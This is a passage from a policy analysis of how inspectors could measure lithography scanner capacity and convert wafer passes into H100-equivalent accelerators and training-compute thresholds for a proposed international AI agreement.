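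Counting scanner hours gives another exchange rate between EUV and DUV. At rated speeds of 220 wafers an hour for EUV and 275 for an older immersion model, one hour of EUV replaces 2.0 hours of DUV on the 7 nm-class chip and 3.5 hours on the 5 nm-class chip. The rate also depends on who runs the scanners. According to a secondhand report on SemiWiki, TSMC used a much lower dose than Samsung and got more than twice the throughput from its EUV scanners. If so, an EUV scanner at TSMC replaced more than twice as many DUV scanners as one at Samsung.

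### The American Enterprise Institute's estimate

China has no EUV scanners in production, so estimates of its AI chip capacity depend on how much its DUV machines can do. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. It also estimated that each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, and that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

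ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales, so they received about 90 machines. If the 70 percent is a share of revenue and Chinese firms bought cheaper models than other customers, the true number is higher. These machines went to the whole Chinese chip industry, not only to fabs that make AI chips.

The figure of 2.4 million passes is 275 wafers an hour multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, with no allowance for downtime, waiting for wafers or mask changes. The institute gives a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour, and at 330 the ceiling would be 2.9 million. ASML reports uptime above 97 percent for immersion scanners, so downtime alone would lower the ceiling by less than 3 percent. Idle time and slower running probably reduce it more.

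At the ceiling, 90 machines make 216 million passes a year. At Jones's 83 passes per wafer, that is enough for 2.6 million wafers, which roughly supports the institute's "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. Half the ceiling would be enough for 1.3 million. Both totals would be higher if the fabs sent coarse layers to older, non-immersion machines.

The factor of one and a half to two has a weaker basis. The institute starts from more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip and says that a DUV-only fab has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. Doubling 12 of 80 steps gives 92, or 1.15 times as many, and quadrupling them gives 116, or 1.45 times as many, both below the institute's range. The 80 steps also seem to include multi-patterning already, because the institute cites Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*, in which a Gartner analyst says that 7 nm logic can take more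 than 80 passes "if 193nm immersion and multiple patterning are used".

At 7 nm, Jones counts 83 DUV passes for the DUV-only route and 60 for the EUV route, a factor of 1.4. At 5 nm, the counts are 111 and 58, a factor of 1.9. The institute's range could still be right for 7 nm, because it refers only to immersion scanners. If the 23 extra passes all need immersion scanners, and between 23 and 46 of the other 60 do too, the factor is between 1.5 and 2. That is plausible, but the institute doesn't make this argument.

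Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, who wrote the report, argue for tighter export controls on DUV scanners and for an end to ASML's servicing of advanced ones in China. A high upper bound on Chinese output helps their case. An inspector would also want such a figure as a worst case, but it is not a forecast.

### Why no exchange rate works like the SWU

With the SWU's value function, enriching uranium in two stages takes the same total work as doing it in one. A lithography unit would have this property if every method of printing a given layer counted as the same total work.

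imec's metal layer rules this out. Let *d* be the work in a DUV pass and *e* the work in an EUV pass. If all three methods represent equal work, then

4*d* = *d* + *e* = *e*

The second equality makes *d* zero, and then the first makes *e* zero as well. No positive weights can satisfy it.

The feed, product and tails determine how much separative work an ideal cascade would take. Real enrichment takes different amounts by different routes, as in Glaser's comparison of batch recycling with a reconnected plant, but any work above the ideal can be treated as waste. A finished lithography layer has no comparable machine-independent amount of work, because the smallest number of passes depends on which scanner the fab owns.

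The exchange rate also depends on chip design. Chen reports that TSMC showed two versions of a basic 5 nm circuit cell, one for DUV and one for EUV, and infers that both are 210 nm tall. The DUV version fits 5.5 wiring tracks at a pitch of 38 nm, and the EUV version fits 6 tracks at 35 nm. Three or four DUV exposures are enough at 38 nm, which is about the limit of DUV double patterning. DUV needs substantially more below that pitch, so a designer who gives up half a wiring track can lower the exchange rate considerably. In *CSTIC 2023*, Chen describes a Shanghai group's plan for a 5 nm process without EUV, with a pitch of about 30 nm and up to six masks on some layers.

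Yield can change this ratio even more. The American Enterprise Institute reports yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's DUV-only 5 nm process. Suppose a fab with EUV gets a hypothetical 80 percent. For every wafer's worth of working dies, that fab needs 72.5 DUV passes and 15 EUV passes, while SMIC at 20 percent needs 555 DUV passes. One EUV pass then replaces 32 DUV passes, compared with 4.4 when yield is ignored.

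The problem also exists within EUV. According to Patel and colleagues, a standard EUV scanner needs double patterning below a pitch of about 30 to 32 nm. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel used one exposure on a high-aperture machine to replace three on standard EUV machines. Other equipment can also reduce the number of exposures, such as Applied Materials' Sculpta, which stretches printed features with an angled plasma beam and in some cases makes the second EUV exposure unnecessary. A fab that installs one can make more wafers with the same scanners, but the scanners' ratings would not change.

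Energy and cost would give different exchange rates again. SemiWiki's comparison of DUV and EUV patterning cites estimates that two rounds of DUV litho-etch use half the energy of one EUV exposure and four rounds use just under 85 percent. One EUV pass therefore uses as much energy as four to five DUV passes. These figures may be useful for planning a fab, but an inspector can't use them to work out how many chips could be missing.

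### Separate accounts

The simplest alternative is to keep separate accounts for EUV and DUV scanners, as states do for uranium and plutonium. Each account would be exact, but with two independent thresholds, a state could stay below both while its combined capacity was significant.

Suppose the parties want to detect the loss of 10,000 wafers of the 7 nm-class chip. They set separate thresholds of 90,000 EUV passes and 830,000 DUV passes, since each is the number needed for 10,000 wafers. A cheat diverts 80,000 EUV passes and 820,000 DUV passes, staying below both thresholds. The EUV passes are enough for 8,889 wafers, which also need 533,000 DUV passes. The remaining 287,000 DUV passes make another 3,454 wafers by the DUV-only route, for a total of about 12,300.

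Inspectors can close the gap by combining the accounts as the cheat does. They would calculate how many wafers the missing EUV passes could support, then subtract the DUV passes those wafers need from the missing DUV passes. Dividing the remainder by the number of DUV passes per wafer in a DUV-only process gives the number of additional wafers. Adding the two wafer counts gives the maximum number of missing wafers without a fixed exchange rate between EUV and DUV passes.

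The value of an EUV pass depends on the rest of the fleet. In the example, one more EUV pass is worth as much as 2.6 more DUV passes. But if only 300,000 DUV passes were missing, they would be enough for 5,000 wafers by the EUV route. The cheat would then have far more EUV passes than it could use, and one more would be worth nothing. An inspector who has only a list of a fab's EUV scanners can't tell which case applies.

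The parties would still have to agree on reference chips and on how many passes each one takes. They would need to revise those numbers regularly, but engineers can check them against real processes, unlike an exchange rate, which has no single correct value.

### Weights set by convention

Negotiators could also simply declare that one EUV pass counts as three DUV passes. The effective kilogram is this kind of convention, and it works well enough for setting limits on inspections.

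A weight of three per EUV pass would work better than the spread of rates suggests, because most passes on either route are DUV. A 7 nm-class wafer would count as 83 weighted passes by the DUV-only route and 87 by the EUV route. A 5 nm-class wafer would count as 111 by the DUV-only route and 94 by the EUV route, so under a cap on weighted passes, a state with EUV could make 18 percent more of these wafers than a state without it. That difference is too large for a cap negotiated between rivals, but acceptable for deciding how many inspectors to send to each fab. The weight also ignores yield, which may differ far more between the routes.

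The side with more EUV scanners will want them to have a low weight in the common unit. China would probably argue for a high weight, and both sides could cite published figures.

### Rating machines by what they can print

Fedasiuk and Torres want export controls to depend on a scanner's measurable properties rather than the buyer's stated use. They list wavelength, aperture, immersion and overlay accuracy, which is how precisely the machine aligns one pattern on top of another. An inspection agreement could use the same properties to decide which machines to count.

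Resolution alone would be a poor test. An immersion scanner can't print a 40 nm pitch in one exposure, so a rule based on single exposures would exempt the machines that SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips. Overlay matters more for these machines, since a fab that exposes a layer several times has to align each pattern with the last to within a few nanometers. According to the American Enterprise Institute, SMIC has been testing an immersion tool, designed for 28 nm chips, for use in making 7 nm chips.

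A capability test works well as an entry requirement, but it can't measure capacity, because two scanners with the same aperture and overlay may differ greatly in speed. Inspectors would still need the rated throughput and number of passes for each machine that meets the requirement, so a capability rating would supplement separate accounts rather than replace them.

### Machines with no public rating

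All the ratings used so far come from ASML. Chinese manufacturers have no comparable public figures for their immersion scanners. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) reports that these scanners are now moving from prototypes to limited commercial use. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Financial Times investigation reporting that Huawei is funding the country's lithography suppliers and pushing their machines into SMIC's fabs. The flagship model reportedly uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, its optics may be close to ASML's, and lens supply could limit how many China can build.

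Until inspectors have test results for a Chinese scanner, they could give it the rating of the nearest ASML model. This probably overstates its output. But the American Enterprise Institute puts China's existing fleet at several hundred DUV scanners, so even if the roughly five Chinese machines built in 2026 ran at a third of their assigned rating, China's total would change by only a percent or two. The error would grow with Chinese production.

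A witnessed test would give a better rating. The operator would expose wafers with 96 full-size fields at an agreed dose for a day or more while inspectors measured speed and overlay. The operator might deliberately run the machine slowly, so inspectors should compare the measured speed with the fastest stretches in the machine's exposure logs.

Only rough estimates are possible for EUV. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, has confirmed that China is working on its own EUV lithography. Langdao Silex's light source produces 15 watts, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). Jones gives ASML's baseline as 125 wafers an hour, or 28.8 seconds per wafer, for a 250-watt source at a dose of 20 mJ/cm². At 15 watts, exposure would take almost 17 times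 as long. A 15-watt machine would process 7.5 wafers an hour if all 28.8 seconds were exposure time, or about 11 if 10 of those seconds were fixed overhead, as on a later ASML model.

This estimate is at most about a seventh of the reference scanner's 75 wafers an hour. It assumes that the Chinese optics lose no more light than ASML's and that the source runs steadily. Li names stability as one of the main problems still to solve. The reported Chinese EUV prototype may also use a different source. Inspectors could use the estimate as a provisional rating, but they would have to revise it whenever the source became more powerful. At 100 watts, the same calculation gives 50 to 63 wafers an hour.

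## Converting wafer passes into accelerator-equivalents

If 10,000 wafer passes are missing from a fab's records, inspectors need to know how much computing power those passes could have produced. The conversion is a chain:

computing power = passes ÷ passes per wafer × dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

Every factor after the first depends on which chip the fab prints, so the calculation needs a reference chip. NVIDIA's H100 is convenient because its specifications are public and proposals for AI agreements already use it as a unit of comparison. The calculation counts EUV passes.

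### Dies per wafer

TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the H100's die at 814 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², or 86.8 times as much, but rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle. UMass' *CmpSci 535 VLSI Cost Model*, a handout from a university course on chip design, subtracts a correction for the edge:

dies per wafer = π(*d*/2)² / *A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* the area of the die. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which roughly counts the dies lost around the rim. For the H100, the formula gives

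86.8 − 942.5 / 40.3 = 63.4

or 63 whole dies.

The formula is an approximation. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several such formulas with exact counts and found that they need different coefficients depending on the die's area and proportions. By exact count, up to 67 dies of 26 by 31.3 mm, one possible shape with the right area, fit on a wafer with an unusable rim of 3 mm. This differs from the formula's result by about 6 percent, which is small compared with the uncertainty in yield.

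### Yield

Large dies have low yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. The handout and Semiconductor Digest both use the same formula for the share of dies without a fatal defect:

yield = (1 + *AD*/*a*)^(−*a*)

*D* is the number of defects per square centimeter. The cluster factor *a* describes how much defects bunch together. It is about 2 for simple processes and higher for complex ones. Bunching raises yield because several defects on one die ruin only that die.

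The best public figure for *D* comes from TSMC. In *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, Cutress (2020) reported that TSMC's 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimeter and that the company expected to get below 0.10 within a few months. The H100 uses a version of this process. With *D* at 0.10 and *a* at 3, the yield of defect-free dies is 49 percent.

NVIDIA can also sell many of the other 51 percent of dies. The full chip has 144 identical processing blocks, and the H100 needs only 132 of them, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still be used as an H100. If the blocks cover half the die and defects in them never ruin it, only the other half has to be free of defects, and the yield rises to 68 percent.

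TSMC's defect rate has probably fallen since 2020. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes company charts that show the rate dropping significantly on every process as production grows, with the steepest early drop on the 5 nm family. At 0.05 defects per square centimeter, the yield would be 68 percent without the spare blocks and 82 percent with them. Some good dies are then lost in packaging. A yield of 70 percent, including packaging losses, is a reasonable assumption for a mature process and gives 44 accelerators per wafer.

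### EUV passes per wafer

TSMC's 5 nm process uses at most 14 EUV layers, according to van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* and Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. The H100 is made on a later variant of that process. Patel and Ahmad's *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (2022) reports that TSMC's 4 nm variants use fewer masks than the original 5 nm process, but doesn't specify how many fewer. It also lists 25 EUV layers for the first 3 nm process, "almost double" the 5 nm number, which implies about 13 for 5 nm. Jones earlier estimated 11 or 12.

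The calculation below uses 14 passes, one per layer, and ignores rework. The number is specific to one process at one company. TSMC's revised 3 nm process has 19 EUV layers. Samsung's has 20, and its 2 nm process will have about 30 percent more, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024).

### Accelerators per scanner-month

The reference scanner makes about 49,300 passes a month, so the chain is

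49,300 ÷ 14 × 63 × 0.7 ≈ 155,000 accelerators per scanner-month

One EUV pass is therefore worth about 3.15 accelerators. The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | H100-class accelerators per scanner-month |
|---|---|
| 14 EUV layers, 70% yield, reference scanner | 155,000 |
| Only defect-free dies usable (49%) | 108,000 |
| 12 EUV layers instead of 14 | 181,000 |
| Every die works | 222,000 |
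| NXE:3800E at its rated speed and 90% uptime | 455,000 |

If the last three changes all apply, one scanner-month yields about 760,000 accelerators, almost five times the first figure of 155,000, which the later calculations use.

This number counts each chip entirely as the EUV scanner's output, although the fab also needs DUV machines. By Jones's count, each 5 nm-class wafer takes 58 DUV passes, so one EUV scanner-month of production requires about 204,000 DUV passes. A fab with no EUV scanners would need 111 DUV passes per wafer. At 6,000 passes a day, one immersion scanner doing all 111 could expose about 1,640 wafers a month. With the 20 percent yield reported for SMIC's DUV-only 5 nm process, it would produce about 21,000 working dies of this size. That yield may be for smaller dies, in which case the number would be lower.

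### Rating the computing power

The last factor in the chain is performance per die. For an H100 it is 1 by definition, but other chips need a conversion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is a measure from US export controls:

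TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. It counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The definition excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

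Multiplying by the number of bits makes ratings at different precisions comparable. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

Scher and colleagues chose operations per second because they consider it the most relevant property of a chip, ahead of memory. They acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their agreement uses the total capacity of a group of chips, regardless of what the manufacturer calls them.

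### How earlier measures of computer speed wore out

Governments have rated computers for export control for decades and have had to change the measure as computers changed. For more than ten years the United States used Composite Theoretical Performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold for national security controls rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998 and rose several more times after that.

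Raising the threshold didn't help once the measure started to rank machines wrongly. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) explains why the US dropped MTOPS as its export control measure. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had come to do very quickly for video and sound, so it overstated their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and mattered more for military work.

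The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only 64-bit operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The lower weight was a rough average of how the two types compared on a range of applications. The new threshold for an export license was 0.75, so a vector machine with a peak of 1 trillion operations per second, rated at 0.9, needed one. A non-vector machine reached the threshold at a peak of 2.5 trillion.

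The agency had also considered counting processors, or adding memory and network bandwidth to the formula, but rejected these options because they raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. An inspectorate for AI chips would face the same choice.

Training and running AI models now mostly involves operations on short numbers, which the 2006 formula excluded as a distortion, so a rating based on 64-bit arithmetic is a poor measure of an AI chip's performance. The United States added separate controls for AI chips in October 2022 and rewrote their technical criteria a year later (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). According to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade rules, exporters of computers still had to give the Adjusted Peak Performance on license applications in August 2026.

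The first criteria for AI chips lasted one year, compared with over a decade for MTOPS. Parties that write H100-equivalents into an agreement should expect to replace the unit.

### Equal ratings, different uses

Two chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in what they do well, first because they may support different number precisions. Suppose chip A performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and supports nothing shorter. Chip B matches it at 16 bits, doubles the speed at 8 bits and doubles it again at 4 bits. Both have a TPP of 15,824 at every precision they support, but B is four times as fast on a model that runs well with 4-bit numbers.

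Designers have been moving in B's direction. Patel points out that NVIDIA optimized its 2020 chip, the A100, for 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's generation for 8-bit, and the new Rubin generation mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. The rise in 16-bit speed, from 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 to about 5,000 trillion for Rubin, therefore understates the progress for anyone who can use numbers with fewer bits.

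Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is the other large difference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for a single user the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory for each token. The H100 reads 3.36 terabytes per second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it can produce at most 48 tokens per second. A chip with the same TPP and half the bandwidth could produce at most 24. Operators serve many users at once to produce more tokens per read, but bandwidth still often limits output.

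A count in H100-equivalents can understate a chip's performance at inference, meaning running a finished model. NVIDIA sold the H20 to China when the H100 was already under export controls. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, although it is much less suited to training. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export criteria because developers now use inference to generate training data and to improve models through trial and error. An agreement that counted only H100-equivalents would have the same gap as the export criteria, because a state could build up chips like the H20 that each count as well under one H100.

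The rating also leaves out the connections between chips. Large models run on many chips at once. Patel's example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which splits a model across 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, but at only about one terabyte per second between chips. Five small chips that add up to one H100-equivalent are therefore usually less useful than one H100.

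TPP is still good enough for converting missing wafer passes into a quantity of chips. The errors from precision and bandwidth may reach a factor of a few, which is similar to the uncertainty in scanner speed and yield. However, TPP would be a poor way to compare the AI capabilities of two states with different kinds of chips.

### EUV passes per gigawatt

Patel works backward from a finished data center. A gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory. Patel gives 20 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer and about 2 million passes in total. The other two rates in the table are assumptions. They are 14 passes per 5 nm wafer, as above, and 5 per memory wafer, the number Chen used for SK hynix.

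| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 84,000 |
| Memory | 170,000 | 5 | 850,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2,034,000 |

The total agrees with Patel's. The reference scanner makes 591,300 passes a year, so a gigawatt takes 3.4 scanners working for a year, or 41 scanner-months. Patel rounds the number of scanners to three and a half.

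Comparing this with the H100 result requires an estimate of how many Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual name for NVIDIA's accelerators) a gigawatt can power. If each GPU draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of the other chips and the cooling, a gigawatt supports about 333,000 of them. Each performs roughly 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so counts as 5 H100-equivalents, for a total of 1.7 million. Dividing by 41 scanner-months gives 41,000 H100-equivalents per scanner-month, about a quarter of the 155,000 calculated by starting from the H100 die.

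### Why the two results differ

The gap is wider than a factor of four, because each pass produces more computing power in a Rubin GPU than in an H100. A Rubin GPU contains two dies, each close to the largest size a scanner can print. At 63 dies per wafer and 70 percent yield, a 3 nm wafer would provide enough working dies for 22 GPUs. The method that gave 155,000 H100-equivalents per scanner-month for the H100 gives 275,000 for Rubin.

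| Passes counted | H100-equivalents per scanner-month |
|---|---|
| H100 dies only | 155,000 |
| Rubin GPU dies only, at 70% yield | 275,000 |
| All 3 nm wafers in a Rubin data center | 75,000 |
| All wafers, including 5 nm and memory | 41,000 |

Memory accounts for most of the step from 75,000 to 41,000. In Patel's figures, it takes about 40 percent of all EUV passes. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the ratio may approach four with the next generation, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

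The larger step, from 275,000 to 75,000, is harder to explain. Patel's 55,000 wafers for 333,000 GPUs come to 6 GPUs per wafer, not 22. Some of the wafers are used for the general-purpose processors that accompany the GPUs and for network chips. Yield is probably also lower on the newer process. But even at a 50 percent yield, the GPUs would need only 21,000 of the 55,000 wafers, and the other chips seem unlikely to take up more than 60 percent of the silicon. The yield may be lower still, or a GPU may draw less than 3 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts, there would be 9 GPUs per wafer.

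Other figures from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, suggest that it assumes about 6 GPUs per wafer. The Decoder reports the firm's estimate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now going into smartphones could make 700,000 Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts TSMC's 3 nm output at 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.6 million a year at that pace. AI chips take just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026, which leaves about 640,000 wafers. The estimate implies 4.4 GPUs per wafer if phones use all of these, and 8.8 if they use half. Patel's figure and the smartphone estimate come from the same firm, so this isn't an independent check.

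Patel's conversion is better for estimating how many scanners a state needs to make all the chips in its data centers. The die-based conversion is better for valuing a diversion, because a cheat can divert the scarcest part alone. A state that secretly prints GPU dies could buy processors and network chips openly and take its memory from declared stocks. The later calculations therefore use 155,000 instead of 41,000. For a fab that can print Rubin-class chips on a 3 nm process, 155,000 would be too low, and inspectors would need to use 275,000.

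### The worst-case assumption

All these conversions assume that the scanner prints only AI chips. The 14 passes that produce 44 H100-class accelerators on one wafer could instead produce about 580 phone processors of 100 mm² each. A scanner-month therefore has an accelerator-equivalent only if inspectors assume worst-case use, which is the largest weakness of this approach.

In practice, the assumption has been far from true. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's production of 3 to 5 nm logic dies. It also estimates that fabs produced about 3.8 million wafers at these nodes that year. At 44 accelerators per wafer, that would have been enough for 169 million H100-class accelerators, and the four designers' share would have been enough for about 20 million.

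The gap between worst-case estimates and actual AI production may be closing. Phones and PCs were the first main users of TSMC's 3 nm process, but AI chips now take most of its output, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share to reach 86 percent in 2027. If it does, a worst-case estimate for this process would exceed actual AI production by only about 16 percent. The overestimate would still be much larger for an older process with many phone and PC customers.

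SWU capacity has a similar ambiguity, but an enrichment plant produces only enriched uranium, while a leading fab may serve hundreds of customers, most of them unrelated to AI. A ceiling several times higher than a state's actual production would make nearly every chipmaking country look dangerous.

Packaging and memory can limit accelerator production more than lithography does. In 2025, the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method for packaging logic dies with memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging can't provide the dense connections these chips need. Even with unlimited logic wafers, the world could have made only about a tenth more accelerators that year. Inspectors could calculate separate production limits for scanners, packaging lines and memory, and use the lowest.

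The packaging limit is the lowest, but it may not stay low for long. By Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS capacity rose from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. Patel describes packaging as much simpler than making the chips, and a new fab takes two to three years to build. A state preparing to cheat could expand its packaging first, while its scanners were still printing phone processors. The limit based on scanners is higher, but harder to raise quickly or in secret.

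Inspectors can apply the worst case only to passes they can't account for. Suppose a fab has ten reference scanners, which make 493,000 passes a month, enough for 1.55 million accelerators if every pass went into H100-class chips. The fab declares that 450,000 of the passes went into phone processors, and inspectors confirm this by examining sample wafers. The remaining 43,000 passes could produce about 135,000 accelerators, more than 90 percent below the original worst case. This reduction is valid only if inspectors can tell a phone processor from an accelerator on a wafer and trust that the samples represent the rest.

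## How large a significant quantity of chips or scanner time would be

A significant quantity of plutonium corresponds to a state's first bomb. A significant quantity of chips must correspond to an equally definite harm. The clearest candidate in a published proposal is a forbidden training run, from the draft agreement in which Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, and published it in November 2025. The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors can convert that limit into chips, wafers and scanner time.

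### Limits on paper and in law

The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People may keep using models that existed before the agreement, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

The draft also requires that any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. A cluster means chips that are in the same place or connected closely enough to work together.

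Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasoning behind them (FLOP stands for floating-point operations). MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but that is known only after training, when it may be too late. The thresholds instead limit the number of operations used in training, which developers can estimate before a run starts and outsiders can check by monitoring the chips.

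MIRI admits that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and argues that the limit should therefore be low. A run at its limit of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars and is smaller than the runs behind two capable open models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). MIRI wanted a margin partly because it expected the agreement to take effect only a year or two later, when better algorithms would achieve more with the same computation. It describes the limit as a gamble that 10^24 operations with existing methods aren't enough for superintelligence.

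This is a weaker foundation than the IAEA's. The experts who set the amount of plutonium for a bomb at 8 kg in 1967 knew that bombs containing about that much had worked, but nobody has built a superintelligence with any number of operations. Legislators have set thresholds much higher than MIRI's limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers at those levels but ban nothing, so their thresholds differ from MIRI's limit partly because they serve a different purpose.

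The United States has also limited chip exports directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped most countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s. A single buyer could import another 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without it counting toward the country's cap. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it.

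In January 2026 the US government opened the way for sales to China of NVIDIA's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. It capped the total at half of what American customers buy. If American customers bought a million H200s (an invented figure), China could buy 500,000. A relative cap doesn't need updating as chips improve, but it rises whenever domestic sales do and gives inspectors no fixed amount to look for.

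### From operations to scanner time

The number of chips needed for a training run is

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *u* × *T*)

*C* is the number of operations in the run, *s* the chip's speed, *u* the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *T* the length of the run. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, it performs 1.04 × 10^21 operations in a month of 730 hours, so 962 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 operations in a month.

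The rest of the conversion uses the earlier assumptions of 44.1 accelerators per wafer, 14 EUV passes per wafer, and a reference scanner that averages 67.5 passes an hour, including downtime.

| Candidate threshold | H100-equivalents | Wafers | EUV passes | Scanner time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations in a month (draft requires approval) | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.7 minutes |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft | 16 | 0.4 | 5 | 4.5 minutes |
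| 10^23 in a month (draft's limit for older models) | 96 | 2.2 | 31 | 27 minutes |
| 10^24 in a month (draft's ban) | 962 | 22 | 305 | 4.5 hours |
| AI Diffusion Rule, one buyer for a year | 1,700 | 39 | 540 | 8 hours |
| 10^25 in a month (EU law) | 9,620 | 218 | 3,050 | 45 hours |
| AI Diffusion Rule, one country through 2027 | 49,900 | 1,130 | 15,800 | 235 hours |
| 10^26 in a month (California law) | 96,200 | 2,180 | 30,500 | 452 hours |
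| Output of one reference scanner in a year | 1.86 million | 42,200 | 591,300 | 8,760 hours |

The scanner times are very short, but they cover only the EUV exposures. A wafer spends months in the fab and returns to the EUV scanners 14 times. The 4.5 hours for a run of 10^24 operations would therefore be split into many short stretches over many weeks.

The two lowest rows are smaller than anything a cheat could take from a fab in practice, because one wafer holds 44 working accelerators, almost three times the draft's cluster limit. Fabs usually move wafers in sealed carriers of 25, which hold about 1,100 working accelerators, slightly more than a run of 10^24 operations needs. The significant quantity for the draft's ban is therefore roughly one carrier of wafers.

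A cheat that used its chips more efficiently would need fewer of them and less scanner time. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization. Under the draft, an 8-bit operation counts in full, so the month-long run would take only 385 chips. Those chips would need 37 minutes of scanner time, instead of 4.5 hours, on an NXE:3800E at its rated speed and 90 percent uptime.

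The later calculations use the rows for 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The lower one comes from the draft's outright ban. The higher one matches an existing law and allows inspectors to miss a hundred times as much.

### Are sixteen chips too few?

One reader of MIRI's proposal objected online that its cluster limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years for one, far longer than the ban was likely to last. Since runs of that size had caused no catastrophe, the reader thought a limit that made them take 50 years would be enough. After allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that limit would be about 64 H100s.

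MIRI's side replied that the draft's limit is 10^24 operations, and that the factor of 500 between the two figures explains most of the disagreement. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in two years, and 64 would in six months. The reader's calculation works if the frontier models of 2025 are the right standard of safety. MIRI thinks those models may be close to dangerous capabilities, so the two sides disagree much more about which models are dangerous than about what the chips can do.

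Scher and colleagues give other reasons for choosing 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. A smaller limit would also be harder to enforce. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even so, they suggest the limit might have to fall to 8.

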